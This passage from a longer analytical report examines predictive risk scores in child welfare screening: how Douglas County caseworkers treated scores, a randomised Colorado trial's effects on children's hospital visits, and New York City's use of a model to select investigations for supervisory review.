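Caseworkers mostly ignored scores in the middle of the scale. When one team could not decide whether the evidence justified an investigation, it opened the score and found an 8, which a caseworker said was about how they were feeling anyway. Another called a 12 "a very neutral number", and a third found such scores "useless". Teams had to choose between investigating and closing, but the county had not set a score above which they should investigate. The chart of removal rates might have helped the teams choose their own threshold, but they did not discuss it.

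Teams had their longest conversations when the score differed from their own assessment, and they mostly discussed what was wrong with the score. Sometimes caseworkers guessed the score before they looked. One guessed 8 and learned that it was 15. The caseworker asked whether the family had much history, was told it did not, and stuck with 8.

Many of the caseworkers' explanations concerned how heavily the model weighs the past. One team closed a referral that scored 19 because the earlier concerns were "from the past" and the agency had already looked into them. Others suspected that the model overreacted to particular facts. One caseworker attributed a high score to "the alcohol" when a report described parents who drank but had been sober for two weeks.

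Caseworkers also pointed to information the model could not take into account. In one case, they thought old allegations against a biological parent had counted towards the score, although the child was staying with a different parent and a new step-parent. In another case of suspected neglect, also with a score of 19, a caseworker argued that the boy was not malnourished, had soap, if only in small pieces, and had eventually got home from school.

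Some of these were good reasons. The model had no data on who was living in the house that week, and the trainers had told staff that it did not use the new allegation. Others were guesses that nobody in the room could check. Caseworkers often assumed that a parent's criminal record had raised the score, but the model did not use criminal records.

The caseworkers' doubts were also one-sided. If a score of 19 is unreliable because it depends on old records, a score of 2 is unreliable too, since a family can score low just because the agency has never dealt with it.

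Eiermann and colleagues found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision. In one, a team had decided to close a report of physical abuse that lacked crucial information. After seeing a score of 16, a caseworker urged the others to reconsider, because nobody could rule out abuse as the cause of the child's cuts. In the other, the team had closed a report of sexual abuse because the agency already had an open referral about the child. After the team saw a score of 20, a caseworker no longer felt comfortable closing it, and the team messaged the colleagues handling the open referral to suggest combining the two.

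In both cases, the score led people to look again at facts they already had, and both changes were towards investigating. Eiermann and colleagues do not report any team that dropped an investigation after seeing a low score.

Eiermann and colleagues also used logistic regression to test whether teams were more likely to investigate when the score was higher. They found no significant association (coefficient −0.02, p = 0.72). Each extra point on the scale went with about 2 percent lower odds of investigation, which is close to no relationship. They take this as confirmation that, apart from isolated cases, scores did not lead caseworkers to reconsider.

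It is weak confirmation because the estimate is imprecise. With a standard error of 0.04, the odds of investigation for a family scoring 15 could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 percent lower to about 80 percent higher than for a family scoring 5. Even a clear association would not have proved that the score influenced decisions, because the team and the model both use the family's history and could agree independently. The transcripts are better evidence because they record the reasons people gave.

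The transcripts have limits. They come from one prosperous county soon after it introduced the tool, before the pandemic moved the meetings online and before the model changed. Caseworkers knew that researchers were recording them, and one remarked on it. They made small talk freely and did not know what the researchers wanted to find out, but people who know they are in a study about a tool may take extra care to show that they think for themselves.

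The recordings also capture only what people said aloud, so they would not show a caseworker quietly giving way to a high score. The researchers could not track individuals from one meeting to the next, so a few confident people may have supplied most of the explanations. The study did not follow the children afterwards, so it cannot show whether the teams were right to dismiss the scores of 19.

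### The trial behind the recordings

The recordings were part of a randomised trial by Maria Fitzpatrick, Katharine Sadowski and Christopher Wildeman, who also co-wrote the study of the transcripts. None of them had helped to build the tool. Each morning before the meetings, an administrator used an online randomiser to decide which teams would see scores that day. The other teams worked as usual.

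Fitzpatrick, Sadowski and Wildeman published the results in 2025. Teams with the score spent slightly less time on their discussions, and investigation rates changed somewhat, according to the summary in *Better Together*. Eiermann and colleagues report that teams with the score were slightly more likely to investigate high-risk referrals and no less likely to close low-risk ones. This is compatible with the transcripts, because a small effect on high-risk referrals would be hard to see in a sample of 207.

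The trial was too small to give statistically reliable results on what happened to the children afterwards. *Better Together* attributes this to pandemic disruption and the method of randomisation.

The method matters because referrals that go to the same team on the same morning are not independent tests of the score. If a team includes a cautious supervisor, all its decisions lean the same way. The formula 1 + (m − 1)ρ estimates the factor by which the sample must grow to make up for this, where m is the number of referrals per team and ρ measures how alike a team's decisions are, from 0 (no more alike than decisions from different teams) to 1 (identical). The recorded teams handled about five referrals per meeting. If ρ were 0.1, an invented but plausible value, the factor would be 1.4, so the trial would need 1,400 referrals to give as much information as 1,000 assigned one by one.

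Changing the teams daily may have blurred the comparison further, because a caseworker who saw scores on Monday could sit on a team without them on Tuesday, still thinking about what she had learned. Douglas County also has relatively few high-scoring families, because the developers set the score bands using data from the whole Denver area, where families are typically at higher risk. A second Colorado trial, which randomised families instead of teams, did find fewer hospital admissions for injuries among children whose cases went to teams that saw the score.

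Evidence from another county suggests that the effects can run in a different direction from those seen in Douglas. Haim and Vaithianathan (2026), in *Predictive Algorithms in the Frontlines of the Administrative State*, studied a large county in the western United States where a technical fault in the case system let teams see scores in morning meetings but not in afternoon ones. They compared the two using about 130,000 records from 2020 to 2023. Teams that saw the score investigated fewer low-risk referrals and put more of the cases they did investigate on a less intrusive track. High-risk referrals were unaffected, and the effects were modest and faded over time. Vaithianathan led the development of the Douglas tool, though small, fading effects do little to promote such tools.

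### False confidence and fear of blame

Caseworkers in Douglas County kept using their own judgment, as critics of automated decisions usually ask, but it is less clear that the score improved that judgment. A team that accepts every score it agrees with and explains away nearly every score it disagrees with can become more confident without making better decisions.

In an invented example, a team decides to close the referrals of 100 children, 10 of whom are in danger. The score is low for 80 of the children, 6 of whom are in danger, and high for the other 20, 4 of whom are in danger. A low score is then a fair reason to feel a little more confident about closing a referral, since the risk falls from 10 percent to 7.5, but a high score is a reason to feel much less confident, since the risk doubles to 20 percent. Across the whole group these changes must balance, because looking at the scores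 doesn't change how much danger the 100 children are in. A team that takes comfort from the 80 low scores and explains away the 20 high ones becomes more confident overall but still misses all 10 children in danger.

Caseworkers sometimes had information the model lacked. A team that knows the man behind the old allegations has moved out is right to discount them, but it should be able to name the fact that justifies doing so. "It's only high because of the history" does not name one, because history is what the score measures. The small reduction in discussion time during the trial raises the same concern. Teams may have worked more efficiently, or they may have ended discussions too soon when the score matched their own view.

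The fear of blame that weighs on screeners elsewhere can push in the opposite direction, towards investigating a case regardless of the team's own judgment. In one recorded meeting, the caseworkers worried that a supervisor would overturn their decision to close a case "because of the score". Their worry had nothing to do with new evidence about the child. Eiermann and colleagues also suggest that fear of missing a child in danger might explain the slight rise in high-risk investigations in the trial. The data cannot distinguish fear of blame from honest concern for the child. The caseworker who no longer felt comfortable about the report of sexual abuse may have been thinking about the child, about her own position, or both.

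The county's plans for reviewing decisions put more pressure on caseworkers who closed high-scoring referrals than on those who investigated low-scoring ones. The developers describe a protocol under which two managers would review any recommendation to close a high-scoring referral while the decision was being made. Decisions to investigate low-scoring referrals would only be reviewed periodically, after the fact. The stated purpose was supervision and training, and it is reasonable to check first the decisions that could leave a child in danger.

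### Whether "a human decides" is a safeguard

In Douglas County, the team really did make the decisions itself. It formed a view from the report and the court records before it saw the score, and it nearly always kept that view. If anything, looking at the score had become a formality. This protects a family from a wrongly high score but does little for a child whom the team has misjudged, and the county had bought the tool to reduce such misjudgments.

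The same arrangement might work differently where staff have less time and no colleagues in the room. *Routinized Deference* (2025), a working paper based on national data from 2010 to 2023, reports that agencies that adopted screening algorithms substantiated markedly fewer allegations but did not investigate more families. It concludes that workers under time pressure default to the tool and that agencies lose some of their ability to analyse cases. Another explanation is possible, because tools of this kind direct investigators towards families with long records. An investigator may well find serious long-term problems in such a family but be unable to prove the particular allegation.

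*Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child abuse hotline staff, found that less experienced workers' decisions followed the score more closely than those of senior workers who had made such decisions before the tool existed. The Douglas County recordings were made soon after the tool was introduced, so, like Allegheny's faulty scores, they leave open whether staff hired later will trust their own judgment as much.

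A score can also change decisions when it reaches someone with more authority. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, ran a randomised trial covering 4,752 child referrals in Northampton County, where supervisors received a score alongside the usual case records. A human made every decision here too, but foster care placements and services increased for the children at highest predicted risk, with little change for the others, and later reports of maltreatment fell. This may well reflect better targeting, but some of the fall could come from the placements themselves, because a child in foster care no longer lives with the parents whom a teacher or neighbour might report.

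Douglas County is well placed to measure whether its staff's judgment is a safeguard, because its teams reach a decision before they open the score. If the county recorded both the initial and the final decision, it could count how often the score changed the outcome and in which direction. It could also follow up the children whose high scores a team had discounted, which would give caseworkers feedback that Allegheny's screeners do not normally get.

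## A randomised trial in a second Colorado county: effects on investigations and children's health

The Douglas County trial could not show whether children were safer when staff saw a risk score. A second Colorado trial, of a similar tool, used hospital records to track children's health. In *Better Together*, the economists Marie-Pascale Grimon and Christopher Mills report that children made fewer hospital visits of the kinds linked to maltreatment when staff had access to the score. But staff with the score did not investigate more families, and did not concentrate on families with high scores. Grimon and Mills therefore have to explain how the score could have protected children when staff did not follow it.

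### How the trial worked

The county, which the paper does not name, is one of the largest in Colorado. It is about 92 percent white, and its median household income is about 15 percent above the national figure. Three or four teams of about six people, drawn from a pool of around 170, met each weekday morning. One member looked up records while another typed notes, and the team talked until everyone agreed on whether to investigate.

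Vaithianathan's group at Auckland, which had built the Allegheny and Douglas tools, developed this one from about 500,000 Colorado records. It estimates the chance that a child will enter foster care within two years, mostly from the household's past dealings with child protection. It does not use race, ethnicity, disability or the new allegation. Staff could look up nearly everything the model used, so the score mostly summarised information they already had. The full list of candidate items is public, but the developers and the county agreed not to disclose which ones the model kept.

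When a household first entered the trial, a computer assigned it to one of two groups, and it stayed in that group if someone reported it again. For households in the access group, a team member, usually the supervisor, opened the score after the team had heard the caller's account. For control households, the same screen showed no score and the note-keeper wrote "No Score". Staff knew about the trial and did not have to open the score or act on it, but their notes recorded a score for at least 73 percent of the children in the access group.

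The trial ran from November 2020 to March 2022. Grimon and Mills analysed 4,681 children on 2,832 referrals, including 2,098 children in the control group. They excluded some cases, such as emergency calls that bypassed the teams and children whose sibling was already in the trial. They compared everyone in the access group with everyone in the control group, whether or not the team had looked at the score, so the results measure the effect of offering a tool that some staff will ignore.

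### What a score of 20 meant

A chart on the same screen showed the chance of removal to foster care within two years at each score. It was under 0.5 percent for a score of 1, 14 percent for a score of 15 and 48 percent for a score of 20, the highest possible. A team that expected removal for every child who scored 20 would therefore be wrong slightly more often than right.

The chance of removal also rises much faster than the score. It is less than a third as high at a score of 15 as at 20. Staff knew this and could see the percentages, but they appear to have discussed only the scores.

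The 48 percent is a forecast of removal, not harm, but the score also gives some indication of harm. In the control group, where nobody saw the scores, children with higher scores later had more of the worrying hospital visits.

### Fewer hospital visits from the same number of investigations

The main result concerns a "harm index" built from statewide hospital records, including emergency visits, starting 30 days after each child's first referral in the trial. For each of six kinds of visit, the researchers subtracted the control group's average from the child's count and divided by the control group's standard deviation, a measure of how widely the counts spread. They then averaged the six results and rescaled the average so that the control group had a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Rare kinds of visit therefore count for more, so one visit that a doctor coded as maltreatment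 raises the index much more than one urgent admission.

Children in the access group scored 0.05 standard deviations lower on the index (p = 0.046). If the tool had no effect, a difference at least this large would occur by chance slightly less than one time in twenty. Children who entered foster care during the trial scored 0.46 standard deviations higher than those who did not, a gap about nine times as large. If the tool had an effect only in the 73 percent of cases where staff recorded using it, the effect in those cases would be about 0.07 standard deviations (0.05 ÷ 0.73).

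| Kind of hospital visit | Visits per 100 children, control group | Estimated change with access | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency, urgent or trauma | 54.3 | −13% | 0.11 |
| Injury | 16.6 | −21% | 0.07 |
| Avoidable emergency visit | 13.7 | −12% | 0.34 |
| Substance exposure or abuse | 7.9 | −44% | 0.06 |
| Assault or self-harm | 1.5 | −34% | 0.14 |
| Maltreatment code | 1.2 | −16% | 0.59 |

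All six estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant on its own at the usual 0.05 level. The 21 percent drop in injury visits is about 3 fewer visits per 100 children. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 29 percent, which appears to come from the children referred in the trial's first year. Hospital records covered a longer period for those children, but the researchers had not planned to analyse them separately.

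Much of the improvement came from a drop in the worst outcomes. In the control group, 1.5 percent of children scored in the top 1 percent of the index across both groups, and access to the tool cut that share by about 60 percent. Roughly 31 children in the control group scored this high, compared with 16 in the somewhat larger access group. The result is statistically strong (p = 0.004), but it depends on fewer than 50 children, and the researchers had not planned this analysis in advance.

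The evidence suggests that the fall in some kinds of hospital visits did not happen because frightened parents stopped seeking care. The total number of hospital visits barely changed, and less urgent visits did not fall.

The agency's own records showed little difference between the groups. Staff investigated about 30 percent of children in both, and Grimon and Mills detected no change in removals or new referrals. The trial was too small to detect even a fairly large change in removals, so it is only weak evidence that the tool had no effect on them. The lack of a clear drop in new referrals is harder to explain. Grimon and Mills suggest that referrals are a poor measure of harm because they depend on who is watching a family. Referrals from the police, whose reports investigators often confirm, fell by 12.5 percent, while those from educators rose by 7.6 percent, but neither change was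 statistically significant.

### Low-scoring Black children

The finding on race is the most striking and the least certain. In the control group, Black children were far more likely to be investigated than other children with similar scores. The researchers' main regression implies the following rates.

| Share of children whom staff investigated | Control group | Access group |
|---|---|---|
| Black, below-median score | 69% | 32% |
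| Other, below-median score | 27% | 30% |
| Black, above-median score | 43% | 41% |
| Other, above-median score | 32% | 31% |

When staff had the score, they treated low-scoring Black children almost the same as other low-scoring children, but the gap between Black and other high-scoring children stayed about the same. The paper's text reports a gap of 60 percentage points among low-scoring children without the tool, but the regression estimate is 43.

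Black children made up only 3.6 percent of the sample, or 170 children, and the smallest of their four subgroups had 23. The trial averaged about 1.65 children per referral, so those 23 would come from around 14 referrals. Different decisions on five or six of those referrals would be enough to produce a change of this size. Grimon and Mills had also registered a different test, which used the whole scale from 1 to 20 instead of splitting it at the median. That test found a smaller effect that was not statistically significant. The 13-point drop in the gap for Black children at all scores was not statistically significant either.

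The paper's claim that access to the tool halved the differences in harm between groups of children needs similar caution. Harm fell more for Black children, Hispanic children, girls and children in families on food benefits than for others, but none of these gaps narrowed by a statistically significant amount. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint result, but this came from a fault in how a statistical command handled the data, which the researchers corrected.

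### How a score that staff did not follow could help

Staff investigated high-scoring and low-scoring families at about the same rate, with or without the tool. This may be partly because, as in Douglas County, the law bases the decision to investigate on the present allegation rather than the family's past. Many high-scoring families were also already known to the agency, which in the previous year had investigated 30 percent of the children with the highest score.

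Grimon and Mills argue that the score helped staff choose better among families with the same score. Suppose 10 of 100 children are in danger and the agency can visit 30. If staff visit 3 of those 10 without the score and 5 with it, the number of children in danger among the closed cases falls from 7 to 5 without any extra visits.

The trial data fit this pattern. Among children whose referrals staff closed, the harm index was 0.06 standard deviations lower in the access group, although this result is only marginally significant. Because random assignment meant that the two groups faced the same danger at the start, the lower harm suggests that staff in the access group made better choices about which referrals to close. Some of those families got other help, or an investigation after a later report, so the difference may not come from the first decision alone. The result was similar but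 less precise among children whom staff never investigated during the trial.

As a second piece of evidence, investigators found injuries on about 11 percent of the children they visited from the access group and 6 percent of those from the control group. The score was not part of their file. They could have found it in the team's notes, but Grimon and Mills heard of no one doing so.

To see why staff might have chosen better, the researchers searched the notes for groups of words. With the score, staff were 4.1 percentage points more likely to mention siblings or custody (p = 0.059) and 4.3 points more likely to use words about time, such as "new", "prior", "now" and "sober" (p = 0.039). Grimon and Mills infer that staff spent less effort piecing together a family's history and more asking what had changed. A mother's old drug case matters less if she is now sober, and more if a new partner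 who uses drugs has moved in.

The word lists are a crude measure of this. The time list includes words for the past as well as the present, so a team that simply talked more about old cases would also score higher. Better evidence is that nearly all the reduction in harm was among complicated referrals, where the notes showed uncertainty, the discussion lasted at least 15 minutes or the child had recently been in hospital. Grimon and Mills concede that seeing any score, whatever its value, may have reminded staff to think about the family's history. If so, a good one-page summary of the file might work as well, but no group in the trial received one.

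They also set out the idea as a small model. A child has a true risk r, and staff see only a noisy signal of it, m = r + ε, where ε is error. Their best estimate of the risk is

E[r | m] = (1 − γ)α + γm, where γ = V(r) / (V(r) + V(ε)).

Here α is the average risk among all children and V is the variance, a measure of spread. When the signal is noisy, γ is small and staff rely mostly on the average. In an invented example where the average risk is 10, V(r) is 4 and V(ε) is 12, γ is 0.25 and staff should rate a child who looks like an 18 as a 12. If the score helps them read the file more reliably and V(ε) falls to 4, γ rises to 0.5 and the estimate rises to 14. The variance of the errors in their estimates falls from 3 to 2.

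The model makes the argument precise, but it assumes that the score reduces noise, which is the point in dispute. It also assumes that a child comes to harm only when staff underestimate the risk, and that overestimating it takes up the agency's time but does the child no harm, which many parents would dispute.

### Comparing staff with a simulated algorithm

If the score predicts harm and staff did not follow it, children might have done even better if the agency had used the score alone to decide which cases to investigate. The law ruled out testing this on real families, so Grimon and Mills simulated it. They ranked the control group by score, assumed the agency investigated the top 30 percent, and estimated what would have happened to each child.

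| | The rule would investigate | The rule would close |
|---|---|---|
| Staff investigated | Use the child's actual hospital record | Assume the child would be no worse off without the visit |
| Staff closed | Reduce the child's harm by an assumed benefit of a visit | Use the child's actual hospital record |

The assumption in the top right favours the algorithm, since some of those children presumably benefited from a visit. Nobody knows how much a visit helps, so the researchers tried a range of values for the bottom left.

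Staff with the score did better than this generous version of the rule for any benefit smaller than one standard deviation. One standard deviation is about twice the gap between children in foster care and other children. The difference between staff and the rule was within the margin of error, so the simulation does not prove that staff with the score were better, but it gives no sign that handing the decision to the rule would have helped.

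A second comparison is relevant to default rules like Allegheny's. In the control group, children who scored 20 and whose cases staff closed later had harm levels almost 0.6 standard deviations above the average. An automatic investigation might have caught some of these cases. In the access group the figure was only 0.1, so the same rule would have added many investigations for little gain. The sample of such children is small and the drop is only marginally significant (p = 0.070), but the comparison suggests that an agency should find out how well its staff use a score before making it binding.

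In the third comparison, the rule alone would have led to investigations of significantly more Hispanic and low-income children than staff without the tool investigated. Staff with the score had smaller gaps between groups than the score alone would have produced, as in the Allegheny simulations.

### Weak points in the evidence

Researchers who choose their outcomes after seeing the data can nearly always find one that improved. The trial's entry in the AEA RCT Registry, where economists file their plans in advance, originally listed dozens of outcomes, including investigations, new referrals, removals and hospital claims for injuries. On 22 September 2022, six months after the trial ended, Grimon and Mills added a detailed list of hospital outcomes. By then they had the codebooks, which describe the fields in the hospital records, but not the records, so they could not have known which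 of these outcomes had improved.

The list did not specify how to combine the outcomes, so Grimon and Mills chose the harm index later. They acknowledge this and report four alternatives, which give p-values from 0.045 to 0.100. The direction of the result is the same with each index, but its statistical significance varies.

Errors in the random assignment also matter. In the first months, the team running the tool accidentally overwrote some families' assignments, so the researchers dropped 238 children. An attempted repair in March 2021 caused two more problems. If a family's children had conflicting assignments, all of them went into the access group, which moved 80 children out of the control group. And if the records listed no mother, the computer assigned each child separately. A family with three such children would be in the control group only if all three were assigned to it, a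 chance of 1 in 8 instead of 1 in 2.

Larger families therefore ended up in the access group too often, and family size may be related to risk. The researchers corrected for this by comparing children from sibling groups of the same size where the fault applied. The two groups then looked alike on 25 characteristics, including earlier hospital visits. To test the worst case for their result, the researchers assumed that none of the 80 children who switched had worrying hospital visits. The estimated effect shrank from 0.050 to 0.041, and the p-value rose to 0.101. The error probably did not create the effect, but the evidence is thin enough that assumptions about 80 children matter.

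The same teams also handled both groups of families. If staff learned from the scores to ask better questions about every family, the control group benefited too and the trial understates the effect. Grimon and Mills emphasise this possibility, but staff who grow used to a summary may instead search less carefully when the screen shows "No Score", which would make the tool look better than it is. Control families did no worse on days when more families had scores, but the estimates are too imprecise to rule out either effect.

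Vaithianathan's group, which built the tool, also ran the random assignment and supplied the scores, and the trial was part of a research programme that she and Putnam-Hornstein led. Grimon and Mills work at Stockholm University and the University of Notre Dame, and a centre at Princeton funded their work. The hospital records came from the state hospital association, so the data on the most important outcome did not come from the developers. This is better than developers evaluating their own tool, but the assignment error shows why an outside group should also control the randomisation.

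### Why the results may differ from Douglas County

In Douglas County, caseworkers reached an initial decision before they opened the score, and in the recorded meetings they mostly explained away scores they disagreed with. In the second county, the team saw the score after hearing the caller's account but before discussing it. Seeing a score of 17 then can prompt someone to ask who now has custody. If the team has already agreed to close the case, the same score counts against a decision they have made. If the benefit comes from what staff pay attention to, showing the score before the discussion has a clear advantage. The risk, which Douglas County feared, is that staff will defer to the score, but the second trial found no sign of this.

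The two trials also differed in how they randomised. The Douglas trial, by Fitzpatrick and colleagues, assigned teams by the day, so the same family could be discussed once with a score and once without. If half the teams see scores, a family reported twice has only a one in four chance of never being discussed with one. In the second trial, children came up for discussion 2.2 times on average, and each family kept its assignment from one referral to the next, which made the two groups more distinct.

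The studies also measured different things, and their results conflict less than they seem to. Neither the Douglas recordings nor the second trial showed much relationship between the score and the decision to investigate. In the second county, the tool's effect appeared in hospital records and in the injuries that investigators found, while investigation rates alone would have shown almost no effect. It is unknown whether something similar happened in Douglas.

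Results differed in other counties. The effects that Haim and Vaithianathan found in their western county faded with time. In Northampton County, Baron and colleagues found more foster placements but no evidence that racial gaps widened. Baron told StateScoop's *Why don't more child welfare agencies use predictive risk models?* that the tool only nudges supervisors to look closely at a family. The nudge evidently led to the increase in Northampton but had no detectable effect on removals in Colorado, so an agency that adopts such a tool can't assume it will get the Colorado result.

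### Randomising families who were not asked

Nobody asked the families in the Colorado trial whether they wanted to take part. Asking would have been awkward because families often never learn of referrals that staff close, and a consent form would have told thousands of parents that someone had reported them. Some would have refused, and if those with the most to fear from the agency had refused most often, the results would have been less useful for the families most affected.

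The best defence of the trial is that it randomised very little, because staff already had the files and kept full control of every decision, and the legal grounds for an investigation stayed the same. Nobody knew which group would be better off, a state medical researchers call equipoise. Critics expected the score to bring more investigations to poor and Black families, and supporters expected it to identify children in danger, so neither group was plainly receiving worse treatment at the start.

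Even so, the uncertainty fell mostly on poorer families. Nearly two-thirds of the children came from families on food benefits, who deal with child protection more often than richer families and have less power to object to how it works. The project also linked the children's files to their hospital records by name, date of birth and sex. Grimon and Mills worked with a restricted dataset, and ethics boards at both their universities approved the analysis. But a parent who takes a child to an emergency department does not expect the visit to be used in a study of child protection, and a university board's approval is a weak substitute for the agreement of the people concerned.

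An agency can make up for some of this without asking each family. It can announce the trial, let a panel that includes parents with experience of the system help choose the outcomes, and publish the results whatever they are. The choice of outcomes matters most. The hospital index measures harm to children that leads to a hospital visit, but not a parent's fear during an investigation or a child's distress at a stranger's questions. The trial can therefore show that children had fewer injuries without showing whether families as a whole were better off.

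The paper's cost estimate also leaves out any cost to families, although the unchanged number of investigations suggests that this cost did not rise much. Grimon and Mills compare the tool's cost, about $280,000 over two years, with savings of $1.25 million. They assume that the tool spared about 20 children from maltreatment and that each case would have cost the public $62,500. They note that many of these children may already have been victims, and that a quarter of the savings would still cover the cost of the tool.

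Parents might also reasonably object that a trial makes a tool look legitimate. Random assignment can show whether a score reduces injuries, but not whether the government should score families at all. Larimer County, Colorado, which may be the county in this trial, was testing a tool modelled on Allegheny's as the trial ended. According to Medical Xpress, the county planned to share scores with families if it kept the tool. Respect for families is a reason to tell them their scores, even if the tool reduces injuries.

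Adopting a tool without a trial is harder to defend than running one, because families are still subject to an untested method without having a say, and nobody learns much from what happens to them. The Allegheny County Department of Human Services, which decided against a randomised trial, concedes that the methods it later used to evaluate its tool are less robust than a trial. WHYY's *An algorithm that screens for child neglect raises concerns* cites an American Civil Liberties Union count showing that agencies in at least 11 states had deployed algorithmic tools by 2022. Few of them had run anything comparable to the Colorado trial.

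Withholding a tool also harms children if the tool works. If the Colorado estimate is right, about 18 of the 2,098 children in the control group ended up among the worst affected because staff had no score for them. That harm would be serious, but nobody could have known about it in 2020, and estimating it required a control group. A trial should therefore last only as long as needed to get an answer, and someone should check during the trial whether either group is being harmed.

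Nobody could have used the hospital records to stop the Colorado trial early, because they did not arrive until after September 2022. Grimon and Mills, in *The Effect of an Algorithmic Tool on Child Welfare Decision Making*, presented preliminary results halfway through the trial, but these concerned staff decisions. The county made the score available for every family as soon as the trial ended in March, so if the records had shown more injuries in the access group, it would have learned this only afterwards. It could have kept the random assignment going until the hospital results were in, and decided beforehand which results would lead it to drop the tool.

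## New York City: ranking open cases for extra supervision

New York City's Administration for Children's Services (ACS) uses its main model on families it is already investigating, to choose which investigations a team of reviewers will check. It does not show the scores to anyone working on the cases. In Allegheny County and both Colorado counties, by contrast, staff had a score while deciding whether to investigate a family.

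### What a flag sets off

ACS began using the model in May 2018. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026), a yearly list of the city's algorithms, describes how it works. ACS carries out about 50,000 investigations a year, and its Quality Assurance unit can review about 3,000 of them, or 6 percent. On the tenth day of an investigation, the model estimates how likely each child is to be the subject of a substantiated allegation of physical or sexual abuse in the next 24 months. As in Allegheny, the highest-scoring child sets the score for the whole case, and the unit reviews the cases with the highest scores. A substantiated allegation is a more direct measure of harm than foster care placement, though it still depends on someone reporting the abuse and an investigator confirming it.

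According to the city's list, reviewers look for gaps in required paperwork and practice, tell the field office, and check that it has closed them. The flag itself leads only to a review, but The Markup's *The NYC Algorithm Deciding Which Families Are Under Watch for Child Abuse* (2025), which draws on internal documents and an account from ACS spokeswoman Marisa Kaufman, reports that the review can have wider consequences. A senior specialist may call a meeting with the investigators and tell them to interview relatives and other people who know the family (such as a child's teacher), refer the family to services, or consult the agency's family court lawyers.

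The version that The Markup examined used 279 variables, including the number and length of calls about the child, earlier injuries, the mother's age, the number of siblings, the carer's physical and mental health, and the family's neighbourhood. Defector's *New York's Use of AI for Family Policing*, a critical article, also lists whether a parent was abused as a child and how the family manages its money. *Using Predictive Analytics to Inform Child Welfare Preventive Services* (Weiner and Chor, 2019), a presentation by two researchers who worked with ACS, reports that an earlier version also used the child's race. ACS later removed race, but its internal audit acknowledged that geography may act as a partial proxy for it.

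In 2025 ACS retrained the model on about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022. It also began scoring families on CARES, a track that handles reports without a formal investigation. The city's list describes the inputs only as ACS records of a family's contact with child protection, so it is unclear from the list whether the model still uses information on neighbourhood or mental health.

Most flags are probably false alarms. In the version that Weiner and Chor presented, 5.7 percent of children had the outcome. A cut-off that flagged roughly the top 15 percent of children identified half of those who had the outcome and wrongly flagged 12 percent of the rest. Among 1,000 children, that means about 28 correct flags and 113 wrong ones, or one correct flag in five. A stricter cut-off would make a larger share of flags correct, but the internal audit still concluded that the predictions were "more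 likely to be incorrect than correct". This error rate is easier to defend when a flag leads to a check on the investigator's work than when it leads to an investigation of a family that would otherwise have been left alone.

### A score that nobody on the case sees

The Markup reported that ACS does not tell families, their lawyers or its own caseworkers when the algorithm flags a case. Nila Natarajan of Brooklyn Defender Services, which represents parents, said that nothing in the evidence ACS gives lawyers suggests that it uses such a tool. A judge who relies on the same evidence would normally not know either. ACS has been watching the family of Karlena Hamblin, a Brooklyn mother who grew up in foster care, since she was three months pregnant with her daughter. She will probably never learn whether the model flagged her case. The arguments for telling parents are much the same as in Allegheny,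 but in New York the caseworkers do not know which cases were flagged either.

Hiding the score prevents some of the problems seen at hotlines. A New York investigator can't defer to a number she has never seen, and nobody can later hold a score of 20 in the file against her. But she also can't dispute a score she doesn't know exists, whereas a Douglas County team could point out that the man behind the old allegations had moved out.

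The investigator may notice only that head office has taken an interest in one of her cases, and she may conclude that the family is dangerous. Reviewers don't see scores, but those who know how the unit picks its cases know that every family they review ranked near the top. Investigators and reviewers therefore both have reason to look harder, and they will usually find more if they do. The 2025 version was trained partly on cases in which reviewers had already been steering investigators towards flagged families, so some of what it learned may reflect the reviews. The city's list doesn't mention this feedback loop, only "data drift" from changes in policy and practice.

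Other agencies also use scores to direct supervision. Los Angeles County DCFS's *Risk Stratification Methodology Report* (2022) argues that heavy workloads and complex cases make mistakes both more likely and more serious, and that supervisors facing them need help managing their open investigations. In the Northampton trial, supervisors saw a score and foster placements rose for the children at highest risk, which suggests that giving scores to supervisors can have large effects on families.

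### Whether the extra review protects children

Kaufman told The Markup that ACS has not studied how the extra review affects case outcomes and that it would not be feasible to design such an experiment. That is hard to accept, because ACS could compare what later happened to families just above and just below the cutoff for review. The unit reviews about 250 cases a month, so the families ranked 240th and 260th are nearly alike, but only the 240th gets a review. The results would apply only to families near the cutoff, but no family would lose a review for the sake of the study.

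The agency defends the model by arguing that someone has to choose which 3,000 cases to review, that staff make every decision about a family, and that the model chooses better than the old method. Its audit found that the model predicted past harm more accurately than earlier criteria, such as whether the child was under one or the carer had abused drugs or alcohol. Kaufman added that no predictive tool is free of bias and that ACS checks whether the model performs similarly for each racial group. Accuracy is a stronger argument here than in Allegheny, because the unit can do only a fixed number of reviews and the model changes only who gets them.

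However, a review can protect a child only if the investigator has missed something, and the model does not predict whether that has happened. In a hypothetical example, one group of 100 cases has a 20 percent risk of abuse per case and gaps in 10 investigations, while another group of 100 has a 10 percent risk and gaps in 60. If closing a gap halves the risk, reviewing the first group protects one child and reviewing the second protects three. ACS might choose cases better by combining the family's risk with facts about the investigation, such as the investigator's caseload.

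### What parents said about decisions they could not see

ACS's audits compare predictions with records and do not cover what an investigation is like for a family. Washington (2026), a social worker and doctoral candidate at the City University of New York, interviewed Black parents three times each and analysed more than 1,200 pages of public records for *Calculated Risks*, a study presented at a social work research conference in January. She used interpretative phenomenological analysis, which relies on long, repeated conversations with a few people to understand how they make sense of an experience.

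The conference abstract reports 39 interviews with 12 parents. Washington (2025), an earlier essay in *Biomedical Surveillance in the Child Welfare System*, reports 36 interviews with 13 parents. If each parent was interviewed three times, 12 parents would give 36 interviews and 13 would give 39, so the interview totals have probably been swapped.

The parents said they felt the effects of being judged by an algorithm in the services ACS required, how caseworkers treated them, and decisions whose reasons they could not see. Several said that a flag from ACS had moved them up the queue for public housing. But only two of the 13 parents in the essay had known that ACS used algorithms, so most were interpreting their experience after the researcher told them about the models.

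One mother, whom Washington calls Kassy, was a 25-year-old student in the Bronx. She went to the police because her baby's father had assaulted her, and an officer reported her to the child abuse hotline. Late that night, ACS workers arrived and told her to undress her son so that they could inspect him. On a later visit, she signed a release for his medical records without reading it closely because, she said, "I just wanted them out of my face". ACS did not substantiate the allegation but still referred her to prevention services, such as counselling, which aim to keep children out of foster care.

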